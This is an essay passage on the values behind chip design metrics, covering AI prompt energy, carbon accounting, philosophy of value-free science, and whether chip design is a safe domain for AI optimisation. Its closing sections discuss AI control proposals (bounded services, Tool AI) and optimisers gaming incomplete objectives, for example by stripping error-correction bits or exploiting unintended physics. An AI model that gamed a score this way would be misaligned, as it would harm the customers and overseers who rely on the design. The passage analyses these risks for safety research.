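Including less efficient data centres accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference, and including more equipment accounts for 0.10 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues argue for the fullest figure because the service could not run reliably without the idle machines. Even this figure excludes the user's phone, the internet connection and the training of the model. Excluding training makes sense when estimating what one more prompt adds, but training belongs in an estimate of the whole product's footprint.

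The median is also better for describing a typical prompt than for estimating total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average, but those prompts still add to the total. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 24 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh and the average is about 0.48 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about half the energy.

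Google estimates the emissions at 0.03 g per prompt, of which about 0.01 g comes from making the equipment. This estimate uses a market-based figure of 94 g per kWh for electricity. With Google's location-based figure of 345 g per kWh, the total would be about 0.09 g.

The researchers count 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, the amount that evaporates at the data centre. They leave out water that returns to the supply, about a fifth of what Google takes, and water used at power stations and chip factories. They call their result orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates, including 45 millilitres from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral's figure came from a life-cycle assessment of a different model, so the two figures may not cover the same water use.

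### What carbon totals leave out

To combine different gases into one carbon total, analysts convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. The result depends on that period. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its fifth assessment, counted a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 tonnes over 20. Someone who worries most about the next two decades would therefore give more weight to methane leaks from the fuel supply of power stations.

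A carbon total leaves out other harms, such as smoke from power stations. Chip factories also use fluorinated chemicals, some of which remain in water and soil for decades. A chip with a lower carbon total can therefore do more damage in a particular town. *Sustainable Processor Design* (Eeckhout, 2026) stresses that sustainability involves much more than global warming.

Combining these effects into one environmental score requires weights, and cooling shows why people might disagree about them. Google often cools its data centres with water because this saves electricity, but plans to use air where water is scarce. Suppose air cooling saved 0.25 millilitres of water per prompt and raised electricity use by 10 percent. Over a billion prompts, that would save 250 cubic metres of water and add about 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide by the location-based method. This may be a good exchange in a desert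 town and would be a poor one in a rainy town, but a score with the same weights everywhere would rate it the same in both.

Using prices to weigh carbon has the same weakness as using them to trade power against speed. Lee and colleagues' tool values carbon at $4.80 per tonne by default, based on the price of carbon credits, though users can change the figure. At that price, the extra 100 kg of embodied carbon in chip X costs 48 cents, which would hardly influence any design.

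Adding up the effects lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another, as averaging run times does. People who live beside a factory may reasonably say that lower emissions elsewhere don't compensate them for chemicals in their drinking water. A team that agrees can set a limit on the chemicals and compare carbon emissions only among designs that meet it. imec reports electricity, water and greenhouse gases separately, so readers can apply their own limits or weights.

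### When efficient chips lead to more computing

A saving per task reduces total emissions only if people don't respond by doing many more tasks. Economists call this response the rebound effect. *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes unsustainable growth in data centres' energy use even though each generation of hardware has been more efficient.

Google's v6e TPU causes about a third as many emissions per calculation as its v4i from 2020. But each v6e is much more powerful, and its emissions over six years are 83 percent higher by the market-based method. A company that replaced every v4i with a v6e and kept the new chips just as busy would therefore increase its emissions. To reduce them, it would have to buy fewer chips.

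Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. If people sent 40 times as many similar prompts, total energy use would still rise. The researchers also note that Google's market-based electricity emissions fell between 2023 and 2024 although its consumption grew. Location-based emissions per kWh fell by only 6 percent, so total location-based emissions would have risen if consumption grew by more than about 6 percent.

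A chip designer can't control how much people will use a chip and can only guess at it. Extra use may also be worth its emissions, for example if a hospital can afford to check more scans. Measuring the emissions won't determine whether more scans, or more advertisements, are worth them.

### What accounting rules can settle

Common rules on what to count would make comparisons much fairer. Without them, one company can report 0.10 Wh per prompt and a rival 0.24 Wh for equally efficient services. Rules could also require suppliers to disclose their emissions. Meta (2024) says that a lack of good data on the products it buys is a key obstacle to reducing its own emissions.

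Existing rules for counting emissions can produce different results because they serve different purposes. Schneider and colleagues follow the ISO standards for life-cycle assessment and spread a TPU's manufacturing emissions over six years. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which companies use for annual reports, counts all of those emissions in the year of purchase, so a company building many data centres reports a large share of embodied carbon. Capital goods, which include computer equipment, made up 4.8 million of the 7.5 million tonnes Meta reported for 2023. Annual reporting is useful for tracking the emissions a company caused in one year, but it doesn't show how a single chip's lifetime emissions divide between manufacture and use.

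A standard can fix the boundary, the units and the treatment of purchased electricity, so that two accountants with the same data get the same total. The people writing it still have to decide which effects matter and who deserves credit for reducing them. Even the lifetime they tell everyone to assume can change which chip has the lower total. Chip Y does if they choose four years, but chip X does if they choose five. If companies also had to publish embodied carbon and power separately, buyers could repeat the calculation for the lifetime they expect.

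## Whether the objective and the subjective can still be separated

Two buyers who plan to keep their chips for different lengths of time can rank X and Y in opposite orders by total emissions without disagreeing about anything. This suggests a general defence of chip metrics. Once somebody has written down the purpose, the workload and the weights, "design A scores better than design B" is true or false, even though power, performance and area may depend on dozens of decisions.

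### True for a stated goal

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a classic version of this defence, with economics in mind, in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He argued that scientists can determine whether a method will achieve a given goal, what else it will cause and what people will have to give up. They can also show that two goals conflict. But "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", he wrote, so the choice between goals is up to the person who acts.

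Weber expected a sound analysis to convince even people who reject the goal it serves. Many chip metrics meet that standard. An engineer who thinks energy × delay gives speed too little weight can still check that B has the lowest score of the four designs.

Weber also warned against treating a compromise as more scientific than the positions on either side of it. If one team weights delay with an exponent of 1 and another with an exponent of 2, choosing 1.5 may settle the dispute, but 1.5 is no truer than 1 or 2. He also distrusted goals that seem self-evident, because they lead people to believe they are only arguing about methods. For example, a design team may work for years without meeting anyone who objects to a smaller chip, but the agreement ends when somebody asks how much water the factory uses.

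Many sociologists now reject Weber's proposal. Hammersley (2017) argues that it is mostly sound and that the usual objections rest largely on misunderstandings.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the defence more precise in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* by separating characterizing value judgments, which estimate how far something has a property, from appraising ones, which approve or disapprove. His example is anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. A biologist has to use judgment to decide whether an animal is anaemic, since the normal number of cells varies with age and altitude. She can make this judgment without deploring the animal's condition, but she must make it before she can deplore the anaemia.

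Some decisions behind chip metrics, such as Bohr's weights for the mix of cells, are characterizing judgments in this sense. The exponent on delay is different when it reflects how much a team wants speed, because no one could correct it by surveying chips.

Nagel also answers the objection that even statements about methods involve values, because people care about methods as well as goals. Suppose a man needs a loan to buy a car and would rather borrow from a bank than from his friends. His preference determines which loan he takes, but he could buy the car with either loan. In the same way, a company may prefer to save power by lowering the voltage rather than by redesigning the circuit, but its preference doesn't change how much power each method saves.

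### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner raised a problem that remains even when everybody agrees on the goal. No evidence ever proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts a claim must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the same level of confidence could be enough for a batch of belt buckles that might be defective and far too low for a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

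A similar problem arises at timing sign-off, when a team declares that a chip meets its timing. Suppose the timing tool calculates that every signal will arrive on time at 1 gigahertz, given a certain voltage, temperature and quality of silicon. The team has stated its goal and conditions, as the conditional defence requires. But the declaration is a prediction about chips that the factory has not made yet, and the tool's model of the factory may be wrong.

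Suppose a company sells chips to a toy maker and a maker of car brakes, and the evidence leaves a 3 percent chance that the chips will be too slow. Another month of analysis would cost $1 million and find and fix any problem.

| Customer | Loss if the chips are too slow | Expected loss from approving now | Cost of another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | $20 million | $0.6 million | $1 million |
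| Brake maker | $200 million | $6 million | $1 million |

If the only aim is to minimise expected loss, the team should approve the chip for toys but wait another month before approving it for brakes. It can accept an error probability of up to 5 percent for the toy maker, but only 0.5 percent for the brake maker. The layout, the tool's report and the 3 percent error probability are the same in both cases. Even the brake maker's $200 million figure depends on a value judgment, because somebody has to decide how to count injuries.

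Rudner believed that this reasoning applies to every scientific claim. Nagel disagreed, because a physicist who studies energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake except doing her work properly. Judging a chip's timing is much more like the drug case than the physicist's, because approval leads directly to manufacture.

### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

The most direct reply is that the engineer shouldn't give a verdict. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to claims and let other people decide what to do. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The vaccine could be for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability that is high enough for monkeys may be too low for children. No single verdict can suit both the doctor and the vet, and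 using the stricter standard for everyone would be wrong for the vet.

Jeffrey's proposal works well for the two customers. The engineer reports a 3 percent chance of failure to both, and the toy maker orders the chips while the brake maker waits. If she applied the brake maker's standard to everyone, the toy maker would lose a month for nothing. The toy maker also knows more than she does about what a slow toy would cost. *Du Bois’ democratic defence of the value free ideal* (2017) finds a similar argument in the work of the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that keeping values out of science maintains public trust and lets the people best placed to use the results do so.

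However, somebody still has to arrive at the 3 percent. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability has accepted that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that she shouldn't accept that either. He listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

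In the timing example, the 3 percent depends on a model of how delays vary from chip to chip. If another reasonable model gives 6 percent, the toy maker's expected loss from approving now rises to $1.2 million, so it too should wait. If the engineer reports only the 3 percent, she has in effect made the toy maker's decision, even though she thinks she has left it to the customer.

### Judgments made before the result

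Scientists make several decisions before they reach a final probability, including which model to use. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how earlier philosophers tried to protect objectivity by separating how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and keeping values out of the justification. Her *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that values have a legitimate role in justification too. Scientists can make harmful mistakes when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret them, and the people who use the results may never hear about these choices.

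Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same liver slides at least three times since then and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven pathologists, working for a contractor at the request of the paper industry, could not agree on every slide and settled their disagreements by majority vote.

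A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and the public may be exposed to too much of it. Treating every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and companies may pay for unnecessary precautions. Douglas reports that Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 evaluation.

The experiment might also have had too few rats to detect a small effect. Each dose group had 50 female rats. If the lowest dose caused cancer in 1 rat in 100, there would be about a 60 percent chance that it caused none in a group of 50. A larger study would reduce this problem, but a two-year experiment with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

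Timing sign-off requires similar choices:

| | Dioxin study | Timing sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How big a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as significant | How much margin to add for variation between chips |
| Data | Whether a borderline growth is a tumour | Whether the circuit ever uses a path that the tool reports as late |
| Interpretation | Whether there is a harmless dose | Whether the delay model holds at low voltage |

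The choice about late paths is the easiest to overlook. Timing tools check the possible paths through a circuit, including some that no signal takes during normal operation. Engineers list these paths as exceptions so that the tools ignore them. Suppose the slowest path is 40 picoseconds late, the next slowest has 5 picoseconds to spare, and an engineer thinks the circuit probably never uses the slowest one. If she adds it to the list, worst slack changes from −40 to +5 picoseconds, although the circuit stays the same. A customer who sees only the final figure can't account for the risk that she is wrong.

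The engineer can resolve some of these doubts by analysing the logic further, which may prove that the circuit never uses the path. But she still has to decide when to stop checking, and a team designing chips for toys can reasonably stop earlier than one designing chips for brakes.

Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence to demand, but can't count as evidence themselves. For example, a manager's wish to sell a 1 gigahertz chip isn't evidence that its signals arrive on time.

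### Hedged claims

The best answer to Douglas is to disclose more. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) accepts that the critics would be right if scientists had to give plain answers when the evidence is uncertain, but argues that scientists can instead report a range of values, try several models, or make their conclusions conditional on stated assumptions. Betz points to the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors as an example to follow. The guidance describes six levels of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

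A hedged sign-off might read: "At 0.9 volts and 105 degrees, with delay model 1 and our list of 212 exceptions, the tool finds no late paths. With delay model 2, it finds 14. We haven't tested either model on silicon from this process." The toy maker and the brake maker can both accept this statement. It also shows that the models disagree, which a probability of 3 percent would have hidden.

Douglas objected that a statement about uncertainty can itself be wrong, so the scientist still has to judge that it is accurate enough. Betz replies that the scientist can weaken the statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Somebody might have misread the tool's report, but that doubt applies to every factual claim and makes no practical difference to the decision, so if the toy maker trusts ordinary facts, it can trust the hedged report.

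This reply is good, but it requires a lot of work. If ten assumptions each have two reasonable settings, there are 1,024 combinations, and at 12 hours per timing run, one computer would need 512 days to try them all. The team has to choose which combinations to test, and it will probably choose those where it thinks a mistake would matter most. Betz acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to examine every uncertainty. He regards freedom from values as an ideal that they should try to approach, which is compatible with every actual report containing value judgments.

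The hedges also tend to disappear before the result reaches the public. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A chip's data sheet usually gives only one maximum clock speed. Whoever turns the hedged statement into "1 GHz" must decide which model to trust and how much risk is acceptable. Betz could answer that this is a business decision, not part of the engineer's findings. That seems right, but buyers compare the number on the data sheet, so his defence works much better for the engineer's internal report than for the published score.

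Philosophers still disagree about the ideal. Sikorski, who defends it in the journal *Synthese*, says that philosophers generally regarded it as obsolete for about thirty years before some began to view it more favourably again.

### Words that already imply a preference

Even a perfectly hedged report may use words that imply approval or disapproval. Betz calls this objection the semantic critique and says that his argument doesn't affect it. Its best-known advocate is Hilary Putnam, who set it out in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Putnam's favourite example is "cruel", which both describes an action and condemns it. He argued that people can't divide such a word into a neutral description and an expression of disapproval, because they have to understand why cruelty matters to recognise a new kind of it. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful,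 but denied that every judgment can be classed as one or the other.

Anna Alexandrova applied a related idea to research in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018). She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. For example, before researchers can test whether long commutes reduce well-being, they need to decide whether well-being means pleasure, satisfaction with life or something else. She wants scientists to keep making these claims, but to state the values involved, check whether people disagree about them and consult those affected.

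Many claims about chips seem to mix fact and value judgment. "Performance" suggests that a chip does what it is supposed to do, so somebody must have decided what that is. "Efficiency" compares a useful result with the resources used to get it. For a pump, the useful result is moving water. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so an engineer who calls one chip more efficient than another has to decide which computations are useful. If a data centre sold its heat to nearby homes, some of that heat would also be useful.

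Calling something "overhead" implies that it isn't part of the real job. Memory with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data has an overhead of 12.5 percent. A bank might consider those check bits the most important part of the memory, because they protect its customers' balances. Google counts cooling as "overhead" for a Gemini prompt, though the chips would have to shut down without it.

An engineer can replace each of these words:

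| Usual claim | Neutral description |
|---|---|
| The chip performs well | It runs these 14 programs 5.14 times as fast as the reference machine, by geometric mean |
| The design is efficient | It uses 12 joules for this job |
| Error correction has an overhead of 12.5 percent | The memory stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data |

Neutral descriptions omit the recommendation that a word like "good" carries. The philosopher Charles Taylor observes that someone who calls a car good but refuses to recommend it to a friend who is choosing a car has to take the word back or give a reason, such as the price or the friend's dangerous driving. Someone who says "12 joules" has no such obligation. To draw a recommendation from the figure, the listener has to know whether 12 joules is a lot and whether energy matters for her purpose.

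The usual words also help engineers decide what to measure. Check bits, cooling fans and idle servers have almost nothing in common physically, and they all count as "overhead" only because people would rather do without them. Without the word, an engineer would have no reason to put them on the same list. This supports Putnam's argument that a purely physical description can't replace such a word in every future case.

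But the engineer doesn't need to share the preference to use the word correctly. The bank's engineers can calculate an overhead of 12.5 percent even if they think the check bits are worth all the transistors they use. They only need to know that the calculation treats storing data as the purpose. Nagel accepted that separating description from approval can make sentences too clumsy for everyday use, but he considered this a practical problem, and he seems to be right for most chip vocabulary.

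The case against separating the objective from the subjective is stronger outside chip design. Nagel quotes an opponent who argues that a factual report on a concentration camp would be a bitter satire if it avoided the word "cruel". But a buyer who knows her purpose can still use a data sheet that gives energy use in joules and avoids the word "efficient".

Some words in the rules for chip metrics are harder to replace. SPEC asks whether a compiler method would "reasonably" help a real program, and the carmakers' safety standard prohibits "unreasonable" risk. A committee can replace either word with a number, as SPEC did with its threshold of 1.75 percent, but it has to judge what is reasonable in order to choose the number. The entanglement of facts and values is therefore a bigger problem for the rules for measurement than for the joules and bits themselves.

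### Objectivity without freedom from values

Freedom from values is only one of Douglas's eight senses of "objective", and some of the others suit chip timing better. A result has convergent objectivity if people reach it by different routes, as when two unrelated timing tools and a test chip all give about 1 gigahertz. An engineer shows detached objectivity if she never lets her wishes take the place of evidence. She would lack it if she removed a late path from the report to meet a deadline. A group has interactive objectivity if its members have to defend their conclusions against one another's criticism, as the competing companies on SPEC's committee do to at least some extent.

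In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to procedural objectivity, in the form of strict numerical rules, mainly when outsiders distrust their personal judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers faced hostile railways, power companies and rival agencies, and developed increasingly detailed rules for calculating the costs and benefits of dams. French state engineers had more secure positions and could rely more on their own judgment.

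Chip benchmarks fit this account fairly well. Companies that compete for the same customers won't trust one another's opinion of a processor, but they may accept a procedure for measuring it. The Green500's stricter rules left entrants less room to choose a measurement that made their machines look better, though the ranking still wasn't free of values, since Linpack might not resemble a customer's work.

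Rules can also turn an impression into something engineers can measure. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, gives an example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). After the First World War, American pilots could say that an aircraft handled well or badly, but designers couldn't work from such remarks. Over about 25 years, engineers and test pilots developed specifications for handling.

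Engineers fitted aircraft with instruments that recorded how the pilot moved the controls and how the aircraft responded, then compared the recordings with the pilots' opinions. One quantity that mattered was how hard the pilot had to pull on the stick for each additional unit of acceleration. If the force was too small, a pilot might accidentally overstress the aircraft, and if it was too large, manoeuvring was exhausting. Robert Gilruth, an engineer at the government's aeronautical research agency, published requirements in the early 1940s that allowed much heavier forces in large bombers than in fighters.

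Tests also showed that the way an aircraft slowly rises and sinks when the pilot leaves the controls alone had little to do with pilots' opinions of its handling. The engineers had a good mathematical theory of this motion, and it had seemed a natural measure of handling, but it was a poor proxy, much as wirelength is for a chip's timing.

Anyone with the right instruments could check whether an aircraft met the finished specification. The limits still depended on what pilots wanted, but they were public, and engineers had tested them against pilots' experience. A phone maker could similarly measure the delay between a touch and the screen's response, and ask users at what point it starts to annoy them. This would give the design team a better target than clock speed.

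This method works best if users want roughly the same thing. Pilots of the same type of aircraft had similar bodies and similar tasks, and they bore the risk themselves. The requirements could differ between bombers and fighters because everyone knew which was which. Chip buyers vary more, and the people who live near a chip factory aren't users. If half the users want longer battery life and the other half want a faster phone, better instruments will help designers describe the disagreement more precisely but won't help them resolve it.

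### Three positions compared

Measurements are the best candidates for a part of chip design that is completely separate from human goals. Basilisk's area of 34 square millimetres and its clock speed of 62 MHz at a stated voltage are the same whether or not one supports the project. But ranking designs from such measurements requires choosing a target clock speed, exponent or failure rate, and nothing in the physics of silicon makes one choice correct. A voting rule can't settle the choice either, since Arrow's conditions are value judgments too. A defender of the separation can reply that these choices belong to the specification and not to the measurement. That is sensible, but it amounts to saying that rankings are objective once somebody has stated the goals.

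The other extreme view, that the distinction fails altogether because values affect every step, makes it hard to explain why people with opposite interests so often get the same result. An exporter and an official may want a chip to fall into different legal classes, yet they calculate the same performance density. In the Pentium dispute, the number of divisions that a spreadsheet performs didn't depend on anyone's opinion about replacing the chips. If facts and values couldn't be told apart, it would also be hard to say what is wrong with moving a late path to the list of exceptions just to meet a deadline. Putnam's more careful version avoids these problems because he rejected only a sharp and universal division.

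The conditional position explains why people agree on a result when they use the same goals and assumptions and disagree when they don't. But it relies on stated goals, and design teams leave many of theirs unstated, sometimes because they have never thought about them. A tool's default weights can set the trade-off between density and wirelength, and power can be left out of a score because nobody collected the figures. If Rudner is right, a full statement would also have to include how much risk of error is acceptable. A team can write that down, but its estimate of the risk may be wrong, and at some point it has to stop checking.

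Of the three positions, the conditional one fits chip metrics best, provided that people take it to require disclosure. "Meets timing at 1 GHz" is close to a plain factual claim for a customer who has seen the margins, the delay models and the list of exceptions. A customer who sees only "1 GHz" on the box is also relying on someone else's decision about how much risk she should take.

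## Whether chip design is a safe narrow domain for machine optimisation

A customer who distrusts "1 GHz" can ask for the margins and exceptions behind it. A program that designs chips has only the score and the limits that its developers wrote. One argument nevertheless treats the score as a safeguard:

1. Powerful optimisation is dangerous when people disagree about the goal or can't specify it well.
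2. The goals of chip design are numbers, such as watts, hertz and square millimetres.
3. Goals in the form of numbers are well specified, and people don't disagree about them.
4. So it is safe to let a powerful optimiser design chips.

The third step is too strong, because engineers who want chips for different purposes choose different exponents. A defender can weaken it to the claim that a company has a well-specified target once it has stated its goals, even if its customers would prefer a different one.

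The conclusion doesn't follow from the repaired version either. The first step is that unclear goals are dangerous, but that doesn't make clear goals safe, just as being sober doesn't stop a driver from skidding on ice. The argument needs the stronger premise that a badly chosen goal is the only thing that can go wrong.

*Safe AIs through engineering principles* comes close to making this argument. It proposes that each part of an AI system have a "clear definition of success/failure", with engineers setting the parameters and the AI producing candidate designs. But it also relies heavily on the program's limits, in that it has no motivation and cannot speak. Another forum member replied that such an AI would be safer but "proportionately less useful".

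### Proposals for narrow AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. Engineering design is one of his main examples. A customer describes what she wants in ordinary language, and one component turns the description into a technical specification. Other components then generate, simulate and score designs. Drexler mentions integrated circuits only in passing, as a field whose design methods differ from those for aircraft structures or chemical synthesis.

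He treats finding out what people want as part of the design work and doesn't assume that the goals are free of values. He also thinks the score has to cover constraints that nobody states. He bases his case for safety on bounded tasks and human oversight, and he expects developers to weed out components that do anything outside their task, because such extra activity wastes resources.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and recommends "Tool AI" instead. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he describes systems with only one of these properties as the least problematic, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow. Systems with two need "major efforts to manage". He argues that people should make the important decisions, and that an autonomous system should come with a guarantee,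 meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The chapter's examples of useful work for Tool AI include medicine and nuclear physics. It discusses chips mainly as a way to control AI, through security features in the hardware.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post from 2025, recommends AI systems that are very capable in one domain but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Its four examples are a drug-discovery assistant, a computer assistant, a programming agent and an AI surgeon. For each, it lists the capabilities the system needs and those it must not have. The drug-discovery assistant, for instance, has to understand the scientific literature but shouldn't be good at persuading people.

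These proposals rely for safety on limits to what the system can do and on people who can stop it. None of them uses chip design as a worked example or claims that a task is safe because its metrics are free of values. Aguirre sees clear metrics as both useful and risky, because an AI system can usually learn to achieve a cleanly defined goal, but nobody can reliably predict how.

Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, suggests that an AI could avoid some common failures if its goal were exceptionally easy to specify. This would also require a trustworthy way to keep the AI from affecting everything else.

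### The case for chip design

Chip design has advantages over most tasks people might give a powerful AI. Power, performance and area cover much of what a chip's buyer pays for, while running a hospital involves far more considerations. Engineers can also settle the trade-off before the program starts, or leave it open. Drexler suggests that AI advisers offer several options with different benefits and drawbacks, and drop only those that another option dominates. A chip program could discard design D, return A, B and C, and let the customer choose without anyone fixing an exponent.

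Having an engineer choose among the undominated designs, those that no other design beats on every measure, works best with few measures. If a program has 100,000 designs whose scores on each measure are random and independent, on average about 12 will be undominated with two measures, 74 with three and 2,400 with six. Real measures aren't independent, so the actual numbers will differ. An engineer could look through 74 designs in a day or two but would probably need another program to sort 2,400.

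Engineers can also check the program's work before it affects anybody, because a layout is only a file until a factory makes the chip. They can simulate the circuit and test its timing, usually within hours or days, whereas a government may wait years to learn whether an economic policy has worked. If a mistake does reach the factory, the company has to make a corrected version. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) estimates that this costs millions of dollars and takes several months. Most companies could recover from such a loss.

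A program like AlphaChip also has few ways to do harm, because it can only choose a grid cell for the next macro. *Bounded AI might be viable* would bar various systems from persuading people or copying themselves to other computers, and neither ability would help with placing macros. The post counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as already bounded in the right way. AlphaChip seems to belong in the same group.

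### What the score leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes a danger that applies even to simple optimisers. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to "extreme values". If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad.

This happens because the program will give up any amount of an unlisted quantity for the smallest gain in a listed one. Suppose a program minimises area × delay × power for a processor and its memory, without accounting for reliability. It can shrink the memory by a ninth by removing the check bits. The score improves and the circuit passes every test of normal operation, but the memory no longer corrects flipped bits. The program might also remove the circuits that let the factory test each chip, since they take up area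 and contribute nothing to a simulation. The factory would then struggle to tell good chips from bad ones.

Russell qualified his claim with "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post that examines the claim, says that it isn't obviously true in every case. It probably holds when the program drives the listed variables to unusual values, but may not when they only have to reach plausible ones. In chip design, asking for the lowest possible power is an example of the first case, and asking for less than 10 watts is an example of the second. Many ordinary designs may meet the 10-watt limit, so the program is less likely to remove protection to reach it. However, the post also counts keeping a quantity as steady as possible among the dangerous kinds of optimisation.

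Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects fixed objectives to become "progressively untenable" in real applications because they are so hard to specify completely and correctly. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. A chip-design program of this kind might ask whether the check bits matter before removing them.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment in which a search met its goal in a way no engineer would have planned. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, and he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit could use up to 100 cells but had no clock to time the tones. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes about a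 ten-thousandth of a second to repeat.

A program began with 50 random 1,800-bit settings for the cells. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. For the next round, the program kept the best setting and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering settings, favouring those with higher scores. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to separate the tones perfectly.

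Even this simple score took care to design. In earlier attempts, Thompson looked only at whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search failed. He also had to correct the final formula because circuits that copied the input to the output would otherwise have earned a small score, and the search would have got stuck on them.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. The working circuit used only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power wiring or electromagnetic fields.

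The circuit worked perfectly over the chip's temperature range during the search, which was about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C it made occasional errors. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final round came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more rounds restored perfect performance. He didn't report trying a second chip, but he saw that a circuit might depend on the exact delays of the chip it had evolved on.

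The score didn't include portability or performance in a cold room, so the program didn't select for either. This differs slightly from Russell's case, because the search left these qualities to chance instead of pushing them to an extreme. Thompson planned to add the missing requirements by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He cautioned that success wasn't certain, because nobody could test every combination.

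Ordinary design tools would never produce such a circuit, because they use standard cells and a clock and check timing at assumed temperatures and voltages. These constraints rule out much of the behaviour Thompson's circuit depended on. Thompson left out the usual rules on purpose, and he thought his circuit needed much less silicon than a human design would. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about today's layout tools, but better evidence that a search may use anything the rules and tests don't prevent, including effects that engineers normally ignore.

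### What checks can catch

Checks work well for requirements that somebody has written down. In their review of language models in chip design, Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2 percent of designs that passed simulated tests failed formal equivalence checking, which uses mathematics to establish whether two circuits behave identically for every input, not just those someone tried. An engineer who relied on simulation would have accepted all of those designs. The formal check protects her much better if she has a trusted version of the circuit to compare with.

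Checking a chip design against a trusted version can't reveal a mistake or a gap in the trusted version. Intel's self-test missed the Pentium's division bug in much the same way. The processors affected by Spectre and Meltdown gave the right answers, so checking answers couldn't have revealed those flaws.

Suppose an engineer asks for an encryption circuit and forgets to say that it must erase the secret key after use. A circuit that keeps the key is slightly smaller and produces the same encrypted text. It will pass simulation and match any reference version that also lacks the erasure. An experienced colleague might notice the gap when reading the design, though this is less likely if a program has written thousands of lines overnight. The company can add a rule about keys once it knows about the problem, but it may have sold the chips by then.

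### Narrow tasks and general systems

AlphaChip could only place macros, but many of the design agents of 2025 and 2026 are general language models that operate design tools. Youngman and colleagues describe systems that divide the work among several general-purpose models, and they recommend adding an "orchestrator" that decides which tools and agents to use and in what order. The task is still narrow, but a model that can write circuit code and run software can do many other things on a computer.

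Such an agent is general and increasingly autonomous by Aguirre's classification, so it would need much more management than AlphaGo. Youngman and colleagues rated 46 published systems and found that autonomy had grown by 8.8 percent a year, while explainability, or how easily people can trace a decision, had grown by only 5.8 percent. These figures are rough because they come from qualitative rankings. But if the gap is real, engineers are losing some of the oversight that Drexler's proposal depends on.

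*Bounded AI might be viable* distinguishes what a model can do from what the whole system can do. A company can expand the system's abilities by giving the model more tools, or limit them by monitoring the model and restricting its access. Some dangerous abilities are hard to remove this way. The post says that a programming agent shouldn't be able to add hidden vulnerabilities deliberately, but designing a secure circuit takes much the same knowledge as designing one with a hidden flaw.

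Human control also takes time. The post describes an older version of Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012, in which the program only recommends actions and a person carries them out. Critics objected that people would be tempted to let the program act on its own because this is often more useful. This already happens in chip design, where Ouyang and colleagues' system turns its own decisions into commands for the design tool.

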